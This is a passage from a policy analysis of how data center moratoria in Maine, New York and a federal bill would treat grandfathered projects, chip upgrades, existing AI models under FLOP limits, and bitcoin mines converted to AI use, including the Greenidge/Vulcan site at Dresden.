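Representative Melanie Sachs, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment that would have let projects seek exemptions. The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for House Amendment to Committee Amendment "A"* describes extra criteria that the state's Public Utilities Commission would have applied to each request. On April 6, 2026, the House rejected the amendment 115 to 29 and then approved the bill 82 to 62, according to the roll calls in PRIA's *An Act to Establish the Maine Data Center Coordination Council*. So roughly 30 or more members voted against both. Some of them may have hoped that Governor Janet Mills would veto a bill without the exemption.

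Maine's legislature gave the data center moratorium final approval on April 14, by 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, and Governor Mills vetoed it later that month. In her veto letter, published by the Office of the Governor, she called a moratorium "appropriate" and objected only that the bill did not exempt the project in Jay, which was under contract and had several permits. She would have signed the bill with that exemption. The House vote to override her veto, on April 29, was 72 to 65, well short of the two-thirds needed.

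Sachs called the decision "simply wrong". In a statement quoted by Mainebiz, she argued that a veto to protect Jay could have serious consequences for ratepayers, the grid and the environment. Mills had cited letters of support from the town, the county and the regional chamber of commerce. O'Connor (2026), in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’*, later reported that the developer had solicited local letters to give Mills political cover, so the letters are weaker evidence of local opinion.

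The project stalled within two months when its planned operator, Sentinel Data Centers, withdrew in June (Connecticut Public, *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill*, 2026). JGT2 revived the plan in November with new permit applications (Valigra, *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill*, 2026). A day later, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" (Valigra, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*, 2026). The data center has not been built yet, and the moratorium is not in effect.

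A cut-off like A11560's might not have spared the project. JGT2 had tentatively planned to break ground in July. Maine's ordinary laws take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns, so LD 307 would have taken effect around the end of that month, and a short delay would have made the project miss the cut-off. Even without a moratorium, Sentinel was not scheduled to develop the site until 2027, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*.

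The legislature could instead have spared any project that had a signed contract and at least one state permit by April 1. That would have covered Jay without naming it. The exemption wouldn't have been trivial for AI, since 82 MW can power about 59,000 H100s. But because the legislature refused it, the state got no moratorium at all.

### Vested rights

Drafters also include cut-offs for legal reasons. In American land-use law, a *vested right* lets an owner finish a project under the old rules after the government changes them. Courts in most states require that the owner held a valid permit and, relying on it in good faith, did substantial construction or spending. New York requires both substantial construction and substantial spending under a lawful permit, a rule its highest court stated in *Ellington Construction Corp. v. Zoning Board of Appeals* (1990). Maine's courts look for significant,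 visible construction under a valid building permit. Washington State protects some projects earlier, once the developer files a complete application.

JGT2 had permits in April, but its claim would have been weak because it hadn't broken ground. A New York developer that had poured foundations under local permits would have a stronger claim to finish that work, but not necessarily a claim to a state permit it had never held. Davis Wright Tremaine lists vested rights among the unsettled legal questions about Hochul's order.

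A developer can also argue that a moratorium takes its property without compensation, which the U.S. Constitution forbids. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking. That ruling supports a one-year pause more than it supports the federal bill, which has no expiry date.

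Courts decide these claims one project at a time, by asking how much the developer built and spent, and when. A clear cut-off avoids many lawsuits, because an official can check the date on a permit or a completeness notice. A cut-off based on the start of construction helps less, since the parties can still argue about whether site clearing or demolition counts.

### New chips in a spared building

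Grandfathering an existing building is reasonable if the law is meant to protect the grid, because the building's demand is already there. It makes much less sense if the law is meant to restrain AI, because the owner can install newer chips that do more computation with the same power.

Suppose a law bars new sites above 50 MW but spares an existing one with 36,000 H100s. If chip efficiency improves at the working rate of 40% a year, chips released four years after the H100 do 1.4^4, or about 3.8 times, as much arithmetic per watt. With all its chips replaced, the site would still draw 50 MW but could reach 10^26 FLOP in 21 days instead of 81. Matching that speed with H100s would take 192 MW, so the new chips add as much computing as a new 142 MW site full of H100s. A second replacement four years later would make the site about 15 times as fast as it was originally.

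At 16-bit precision, the actual gain from Nvidia's H100 to its Rubin was smaller than that, and at 8-bit it was larger. Even under a complete ban on new sites, total computing could grow by about 40% a year if owners everywhere kept replacing their chips, so the ban would slow AI but wouldn't stop it.

Replacing old servers is harder than it looks from the arithmetic. A hall with air-cooled racks that each hold one or two H100 servers can't simply take a Rubin rack, which draws far more power. The owner would have to install liquid cooling and heavier wiring. Inspectors could look for this work, and it may require new permits.

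### Whether new chips are an upgrade

The federal bill is the most likely of the four to stop a chip replacement. It bars "upgrading" existing AI data centers, and its definition of a data center includes equipment "such as server racks". Replacing H100 racks with Rubin racks fits that wording well. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading", and an owner could argue that it refers only to building work because it appears next to "construction". The bill's official title mentions only the construction of new data centers. Swapping a failed chip for an identical one is presumably allowed, but the manufacturer may no longer sell that model, and it's unclear whether replacing it with a newer one would count as upgrading.

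The word "expansion", from Representative Ocasio-Cortez's announcement of the House version, fits worse because the site's floor area and power supply stay the same.

Hochul's order covers "construction or expansion" and pauses only discretionary state permits. Replacing chips needs no such permit by itself, though a new cooling system might need one if it used much more water. A11560 would restrict replacements even less, because the DEC could modify the site's existing permits during the pause. LD 307 also applied to towns, so it might have stopped some replacements indirectly. A town that required a building permit for the new cooling system couldn't have issued one if the work counted as constructing a data center.

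A drafter who wants to restrain AI could let owners replace any hardware as long as the site's total computing speed doesn't rise. The owner would register that speed at the cut-off date, and the law would have to specify the numerical precision at which it is measured, as with any computing threshold. The site with 36,000 H100s could switch to about 9,000 Rubin chips, which match the H100s' total 16-bit speed while drawing 22.5 MW. This would free more than half of the site's power for other customers.

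### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The United States has faced a similar problem with power plants since the Clean Air Act of 1970, which set federal emission standards for new plants and largely left existing ones to the states. An existing plant had to meet the new-plant standards if its owner modified it, which the Act defined as making a physical or operational change that increased the plant's emissions of a pollutant. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit program for major new plants and major modifications.

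Many supporters expected the old plants to close as they wore out. But owners replaced worn parts and kept many of the plants running for decades, relying on a regulatory exception for routine maintenance, repair and replacement. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that replacing major components such as steam drums at an old Wisconsin coal plant wasn't routine. In 2003 the EPA tried to draw a clearer line by treating many replacements as routine if they cost no more than 20% of the unit's value. Another appeals court struck down that rule in 2006 because the Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions.

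The closest parallel to the dispute over chips is the Supreme Court case *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Duke had replaced or redesigned boiler tubes so that its plants could run for more hours. It argued that this was not a modification because the plants emitted no more pollution per hour. The Court held that the EPA's permit rules could count annual emissions instead. An owner who installed new chips in a data center could likewise argue that its megawatts hadn't changed, and the argument's success would depend on whether the law measured power or computing.

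Economists have found that the exemption affected investment, but the evidence that it made the air dirtier is weaker. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 electric utilities and found that the stricter treatment of new plants led companies to keep old equipment longer. It found no significant effect of that aging on emissions. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that when the government enforced New Source Review more aggressively, owners invested less in the plants most at risk of losing their exemption, but emissions did not change detectably.

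Under a limit on data centers, the same behavior could be useful, because a data center that keeps its old chips does less computing than one with new chips, whereas an old coal plant that stays open may pollute more than its replacement would. If replacing chips ended a site's exemption, many owners would keep the old ones, and the growth of AI computing would slow. However, the old chips would use more electricity for each operation, which matters to a sponsor who also wants to protect the grid.

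In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cap sulfur dioxide emissions from the power industry as a whole, including old plants that had escaped the earlier standards. A cap on total computing would similarly cover data centers of any age, though a regulator would have to count the chips in all of them.

### Models that already exist

A FLOP line needs its own grandfathering rules, because a developer may already have released a model above the line or be halfway through training one. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the Act's FLOP line. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers also don't have to retrain an old model when that is impossible or would be a disproportionate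 burden.

The guidelines treat any further training by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. A company could therefore argue that an old model keeps its August 2027 deadline even after substantial reinforcement learning. The company could use this argument only until that date.

California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial, so each company largely sets its own test.

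These laws leave training lawful, so they need no rule on whether a prohibited run may finish. A treaty with a FLOP ceiling would need one. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 50 MW of H100s, which takes 162 days, and a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP takes effect on day 60. The run has used about 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP by then and would reach the ceiling on day 81. If the developer had to stop there, it would lose half of the planned training but still have a usable model, because developers save copies throughout a run. The model would probably be somewhat worse than one planned for 10^26 FLOP from the start. The case for letting work finish is weaker for models than for data centers, because a half-built data center is useless.

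If the ceiling took effect on day 100, the run would already have passed it, at about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The drafter would then have to decide whether the developer could keep the latest copy of the model. A treaty that let runs finish would also need to hold each developer to a total it had registered well before the cut-off. Otherwise developers could start enormous runs the day before and continue them for years.

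Further training of a spared model is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer had used 10^26 FLOP to train a model before a treaty set a ceiling of 10^25. If the treaty counted the model's lifetime total, the developer couldn't train it any further, even to fix a dangerous behavior. If the treaty counted only new training, the developer could add up to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the original. OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute to turn it into o1, which was far better at science and mathematics. The EU's one-third rule for outside companies would permit 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the ceiling.

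A better rule would give each spared model a small allowance for repairs, perhaps 1% of the compute originally used to train it. All later training would count against that allowance, no matter who did it. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, for example, would be allowed another 10^24. An inspector would still need to check that the developer used the allowance only for repairs.

### Generous and strict cut-offs

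Supporters of a generous cut-off can argue that developers spent their money lawfully, that abandoned building sites help nobody, and that sparing existing projects prevents lawsuits. They can also point to Maine, where the governor would not sign a bill because it lacked one exemption.

Those who want a strict cut-off can reply that the existing sites have the most computing. Sparing SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 while barring a new 25 MW site makes little sense to someone worried about the most powerful models. Grandfathering also protects incumbents from competition. A company with a spared site can charge more for its computing if nobody else can build a rival site, which gives it a reason to lobby to keep both the ban on newcomers and its own exemption.

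Both sides could get much of what they want if a law treated the building and its computing separately. The law could let owners finish and operate any site they had begun by the time the bill was introduced, but freeze each site's computing speed at that of the chips already installed or on order. This would protect most of the investment. Owners would still object, because many bought land and power expecting to install better chips later. But a law restraining AI is meant to limit that growth, and developers who have not yet bought the chips have a weaker claim to fairness than those who have already started construction.

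For models, the equivalent would be to allow continued use of existing ones but restrict their further training. Even a very strict law couldn't withdraw every existing model, because anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 405B can keep running it and a regulator would have no practical way to find every copy.

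## How converted bitcoin mines would be classified

A bitcoin mine can have as large a power supply as an AI data center and do no AI computing at all. If its owner replaces the mining machines with AI chips, the site's megawatts can stay the same while its AI computing capacity rises from zero. Under a megawatt limit, this conversion might count as continued use of an old site, but under a limit on computing capacity, it has the same effect as building a new one.

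### What a conversion keeps and what it replaces

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's shared ledger, which earns the winner new bitcoin. A mining machine runs the batch through a fixed function called SHA-256, changes a number and tries again, often more than a hundred trillion times a second, until the result falls below a target. Mining chips are built to compute only this function, so they can't do the arithmetic that trains an AI model. Even under California's SB 53, which counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, a 100 MW mine adds nothing to a training total.

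The owner of a converted mine keeps the land, the grid connection and the substation, which lowers the voltage of the incoming power. The connection is often the most valuable part, because a new one can take years to get. Most of the rest has to change. Many mines cool their machines with large fans and have little backup power, since an outage only stops their income until the power returns. AI customers usually expect continuous service, and their chips need much more cooling and fast network links.

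CoinShares, a digital-asset investment firm, estimates that mining infrastructure costs $0.7 million to $1 million per megawatt and AI infrastructure costs $8 million to $15 million. Building 100 MW for AI would cost $800 million to $1.5 billion, compared with at most $100 million for mining. The AI range probably excludes the chips, because a megawatt powers about 700 H100s, which would cost about $18 million at an assumed $25,000 each.

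A 100 MW mine refitted for AI could hold about 71,000 H100s and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 40 days. With Rubin chips at 8-bit precision, it would take about four days. The U.S. Energy Information Administration estimated in 2024 that 101 American mines could together draw about 10.3 gigawatts, which is half the capacity of the 99 AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. Many mines are too remote for AI or have too unreliable a power supply, but a ban on new sites that did not cover conversions could still allow several gigawatts of AI computing.

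### The Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake

New York's best-known case is a former coal plant at Dresden, in the town of Torrey. Atlas Holdings, a private equity firm, bought it in 2014, reopened it as a natural gas plant in 2017 and began mining bitcoin there in 2019 through a subsidiary, Greenidge Generation.

Misdary (2026), in *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center*, gives the mine a capacity of 107 MW, but that is roughly the size of the power plant. According to investor slides in Vulcan Infrastructure and Power's *Form 8-K* (2026), the plant can generate 104 MW, and the mine can use 64 MW of it "behind the meter", directly from the plant. The company's president told a town meeting in October that the mine was using about 60 MW, according to *Environmental group plans Penn Yan protest, pushes Torrey data center moratorium* (2026).

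Mining there had become unprofitable. In the first half of 2026, the company spent 171.5% of a bitcoin's value to mine one, as Mantius (2026) reports in *Dresden power plant could shift from Bitcoin mining to AI data centers*. In the same period, it earned $20 million from selling power and generating capacity but only $4.2 million from mining and hosting other companies' machines, according to Vulcan Infrastructure and Power's *Form 10-Q* (2026).

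On July 20, six days after Governor Hochul signed her order, Greenidge announced that it was becoming Vulcan Infrastructure and Power and would focus on sites for AI. It had asked for 260 MW from the grid. It has approval for 60 MW, and Misdary found a request for the other 200 MW in the grid operator's records.

The DEC, the state's environmental agency, would not tell Misdary whether the pause applied to Vulcan. It said only that it had received no new applications about a change from mining to data center operations. Hochul's office referred questions to the DEC. In October, the DEC's commissioner repeated in a letter that no application had arrived. Vulcan tells investors in its slides that the moratorium "does not impact existing data centers".

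The latest plan is much smaller. In a quarterly report on November 16, Vulcan described a possible 14 MW AI facility in modular units that would replace existing equipment, according to *What an AI project at Dresden could mean for Seneca Lake* (2026). The company has made no binding commitment to build it and still needs customers, financing and approvals. Vulcan must also soon remove 17,090 of its mining machines from Dresden under a December 3 settlement, according to Basis Desk's *Greenidge Settles Mining Hosting Arbitration for $2.8M* (2026).

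Fourteen megawatts could power about 5,600 Rubin chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 30 days at 8-bit precision.

### TeraWulf's earlier start at Lake Mariner

TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, began converting its Lake Mariner campus on Lake Ontario well before Hochul's order. In December 2024 it leased about 60 MW of computing capacity there to Core42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. In August 2025 it leased about 360 MW more to Fluidstack, a cloud company, with Google guaranteeing part of Fluidstack's obligations. Much of this capacity is in new buildings beside the mine, so TeraWulf is reusing the site and its power supply more than the old mining halls.

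TeraWulf has a better claim than Vulcan to be running an existing data center, because its Lake Mariner site had AI customers before July 14, while Vulcan had only plans. But the order could still pause another hall at Lake Mariner as an expansion if TeraWulf needed a discretionary DEC permit for it and had not completed the application by the cut-off. Replacing the last mining machines inside an existing building would be harder to classify.

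### Is a mine already a data center under the order?

A bitcoin mine doesn't provide the storage, cloud computing or content delivery that Executive Order 62 describes, at least in the ordinary sense. A broad reading could still include it, because the order refers to "internal operations" and high-density computing. Vulcan's quarterly filing already calls its mines "datacenters", but a governor's order shouldn't be interpreted according to a company's label.

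Vulcan is better off if its 64 MW mine already counts as a data center. The order pauses only construction and expansion, and Vulcan can then argue that replacing the mine's machines at the same power is neither. If the mine isn't a data center, a full conversion creates a new 64 MW data center, which looks much more like construction.

The 14 MW plan would probably avoid the pause whether or not the mine counts as a data center. If it doesn't, the AI facility is far below 50 MW. If it does, the plan replaces part of an existing data center without adding power. It would be much harder to argue that connecting another 200 MW for AI isn't an expansion.

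Even then, the order applies only if Vulcan needs a discretionary DEC permit. The grid operator handles the power request, and according to Vulcan Infrastructure and Power's *Locations*, the company signed a five-year air permit with the state in November 2025. A refit that used the same generators and no more lake water might need no new DEC approval. The conversion could then go ahead while the DEC continued to report, accurately, that it had received no application.

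### A11560's exception for old permits

A11560 probably covers mines more clearly than the order does, because its definition includes "computing infrastructure". It also lets the state's Public Service Commission add "other related services and functions", so the commission could try to settle the matter by adding mining.

But the bill's one-year pause exempts the modification or renewal of "any previously issued permit", and the text published by the New York State Senate doesn't require the old permit to have been for a data center. Vulcan could therefore argue that the exemption covers changes to the power plant's permits, even if officials decided that the mine had never been a data center. Vulcan might be able to add backup generators by modifying the plant's air permit, because a large plant's air permit covers many pieces of equipment. A conversion that needed a new permit would have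 to wait until the pause ended, unless Vulcan could use the exemption for data centers that had already begun construction.

The exception for modifications applies only to the pause. A separate clause, which has no such exception, bars the DEC from issuing any permit for a large data center unless the developer held a public hearing in the host community at least three months earlier. That clause refers to a "proposed" data center "to be constructed", so Vulcan could argue that it doesn't cover an existing site.

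The bill's payments to host communities also depend on how officials classify the mine. If Vulcan's mine counts as an existing data center, converting all 64 MW adds no load and triggers no payments. Otherwise, the converted mine counts as a new data center and Vulcan has to pay.

A converted mine classified as a data center would also be subject to the bill's renewable-energy rules, which would be a real burden for a company that powers its computers from its own gas plant.

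### The federal bill and a FLOP line

The U.S. Senate bill's equipment test already classifies a bitcoin mine as an AI data center if it is above 20 MW and cools its machines' components with liquid, even though the mine can't run AI models. Because the bill bars "upgrading", the owner couldn't convert the mine to AI use and perhaps couldn't install better mining machines either.

An air-cooled mine generally meets the test only once its owner installs dense racks or liquid cooling. However, a modern mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so six on one shelf exceed the bill's threshold of 20 kilowatts per rack. An inspector could count the shelf as a "server rack", which would make many air-cooled mines AI data centers too.

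The bill would probably stop Vulcan's 14 MW project, because the whole site exceeds 20 MW and the new racks would almost certainly be dense. Vulcan might argue that placing modular units on an existing site isn't construction, but if the site already met the definition, the work would look like an upgrade.

A FLOP limit applies only to a developer that uses the site for a large enough training run. It does not apply to the site itself at any stage, even at 264 MW.

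The table applies the four rules to Dresden, assuming that the mine is air-cooled and that its shelves don't count as server racks.

| Project | Executive Order 62 | A11560 | Federal bill | 10^26 FLOP line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep mining at 64 MW | Not paused | Existing permits can continue | Not covered | Not affected |
| Replace some mining machines with 14 MW of AI | Probably not paused | Probably allowed | Probably barred | Affects only a developer whose run crosses it |
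| Convert all 64 MW | Unclear | Probably allowed if it needs only modified permits | Barred | Same |
| Convert 64 MW and add 200 MW | Paused if it needs a discretionary DEC permit | New permits paused; modified ones may be allowed | Barred | Same |

### Local rules and the 2022 mining law

Towns can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming both uses. Bradley's *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium* (2026) reported that Plattsburgh planned an October 15 hearing and vote on a pause for "certain high energy use facilities". The debate covered both mining and data centers. The city had already paused new bitcoin mines in 2018, after miners drawn by its cheap hydropower pushed up residents' bills. Towns don't need to rewrite a rule based on high energy use each time a new industry seeks the same electricity.

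In Lansing, near Ithaca, the town board voted 3–2 on November 18 to prohibit both data centers and cryptocurrency mines. That may not be enough, because a protest by landowners could raise the requirement to four votes, as *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026) explains. TeraWulf, which wants to build a 300 MW AI data center in the town, submitted the protest petition, according to readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), a press release from the ban's supporters. In Torrey, opponents of Vulcan's plans want a moratorium on new or expanding operations of both kinds. That wording might not cover a mine converted to a data center at the same power, so the town would do better to name conversions too.

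New York has also regulated mining at the state level. In 2021 Assemblymember Anna Kelles, later one of the legislators behind A11560, proposed a three-year moratorium on energy-intensive mining, as Mantius (2021) reported in *Crypto mining moratorium bill targets big energy users*. The law Hochul signed in November 2022 was narrower. For two years, it stopped the DEC from issuing new air permits to fossil-fuel power plants that supplied bitcoin mines directly. It also barred permit renewals that would let a mine use more electricity. Greenidge kept mining while it fought the state over its existing permit.

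The 2022 law had no megawatt threshold, so it covered a small mine beside a gas plant but not a very large one on grid power. Its coverage also depended on what the computers did. If a plant's owner had replaced its mining machines with AI chips while the law was in force, the law would no longer have applied, even though the plant could have burned just as much gas. The rule on renewals is the more useful precedent for conversions, because it compared a site's electricity use before and after a change.

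### What a moratorium does to the price of a powered site

If a state stops new data centers but allows conversions, a mine's grid connection becomes more valuable because developers have fewer alternatives. If the state blocks conversions too, the site is worth only what its owner can earn from mining, selling power or some other business. At Dresden, mining was losing money. A clause on conversions can therefore determine much of a company's value.

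According to Vulcan's slides, the company sold a site in South Carolina for $18 million in cash after securing 60 MW of power for it, or $300,000 per megawatt. Vulcan will receive up to $18 million more if the buyer obtains another 100 MW. At that price per megawatt, the 64 MW at Dresden would be worth about $19 million, roughly three-fifths of Vulcan's stock market value in mid-July. The slides list comparable companies at $417,000 to $3.7 million per megawatt of existing and planned power, against $94,000 for Vulcan. Vulcan chose these comparisons to persuade investors that its shares were cheap, and much of the planned power may never become available.

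Mantius thinks Vulcan's new investors want its "coveted access to the New York grid". That's plausible, but it doesn't show that Hochul's order raised the site's value. Vulcan's shares rose from $1.71 on July 17 to $1.84 on August 14, but in that period the company also announced a $39.4 million investment and a plan to pay off most of its debt. Better evidence would be a comparison of sale prices for similar powered sites in New York and a state without a moratorium, before and after July 2026.

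### Added load or added AI

Owners can argue that a conversion puts no new burden on the grid. The site already has its connection, and 64 MW of AI chips replace 64 MW of mining machines. Reusing an industrial site also avoids clearing land for a new one.

This argument is weaker than it sounds because miners can switch off when electricity is scarce. Vulcan says it sent 99% of the plant's output to the grid during a heat wave in June 2025. An AI customer is unlikely to accept losing almost all its power. Under Vulcan's plan, when prices are high, the plant would sell up to 100 MW while the data center took 60 MW from the grid, for a net supply of at most 40 MW. If the plant sent out 99% of its full output, it would supply about 103 MW. The grid would therefore lose about 63 MW when it needed power most, even though the site's rated capacity hadn't changed.

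Lisa Perfetto, an attorney at the environmental group Earthjustice, told Misdary there isn't much difference between mining and running a data center. This is a fair point about pollution, but it could help Vulcan legally, because if the two uses are alike, the company can say it is continuing an existing use.

For someone trying to restrain AI, bitcoin mining and AI computing are completely different uses. A converted mine adds as much AI computing as a new site with the same chips, and it may open sooner. A drafter with this aim has little reason to consider the age of the substation.

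These views lead to different legal wording:

- *Change of use* treats a site as new when its owner switches it from mining to AI.
- *Added load* covers a project that increases the site's electricity demand by a set amount.
- *Installed chips* applies a capacity line to the site's AI hardware, whatever was there before.

The next table applies them to Dresden. It assumes a 20 MW limit on added load and a chip limit of 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision, which is what 50 MW of H100s can do.

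| Wording | 14 MW of AI replaces mining | All 64 MW converted | 64 MW converted and 200 MW added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of use | Covered, unless the law sets a minimum size | Covered | Covered |
| Added load | Not covered | Covered only if the law measures grid demand at peak times | Covered |
| Installed chips | Covered with Rubin chips, but not with H100s | Covered | Covered |

A change-of-use test is the easiest to explain, but owners can convert a little at a time. The law would need to specify whether converting 14 MW out of 64 counts as a change, and it would have to require the owner to report the conversion, since the DEC may never receive an application. It should also cover empty sites. If Vulcan removes its mining machines this winter and installs AI chips two years later, the site shouldn't automatically qualify as an existing use. Similarly, under zoning law, an owner who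 abandons a protected use generally loses the right to resume it.

An added-load test suits Hochul's purpose better, provided it measures how much power the site draws from the grid, or stops supplying to it, during peak demand. Comparing only the computers' total electricity use would miss the loss of about 63 MW at Dresden. Under the peak-demand test, an owner could convert a mine without penalty by guaranteeing that the AI site would switch off as readily as the mine did.

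For the federal sponsors, installed chips are the better test. A bitcoin mine starts with no AI capacity, so its owner has none to claim as existing, and the law can ignore the mine until AI hardware arrives. The owner should have to register the AI chips before turning them on, because the utility bill might be the same before and after the conversion.
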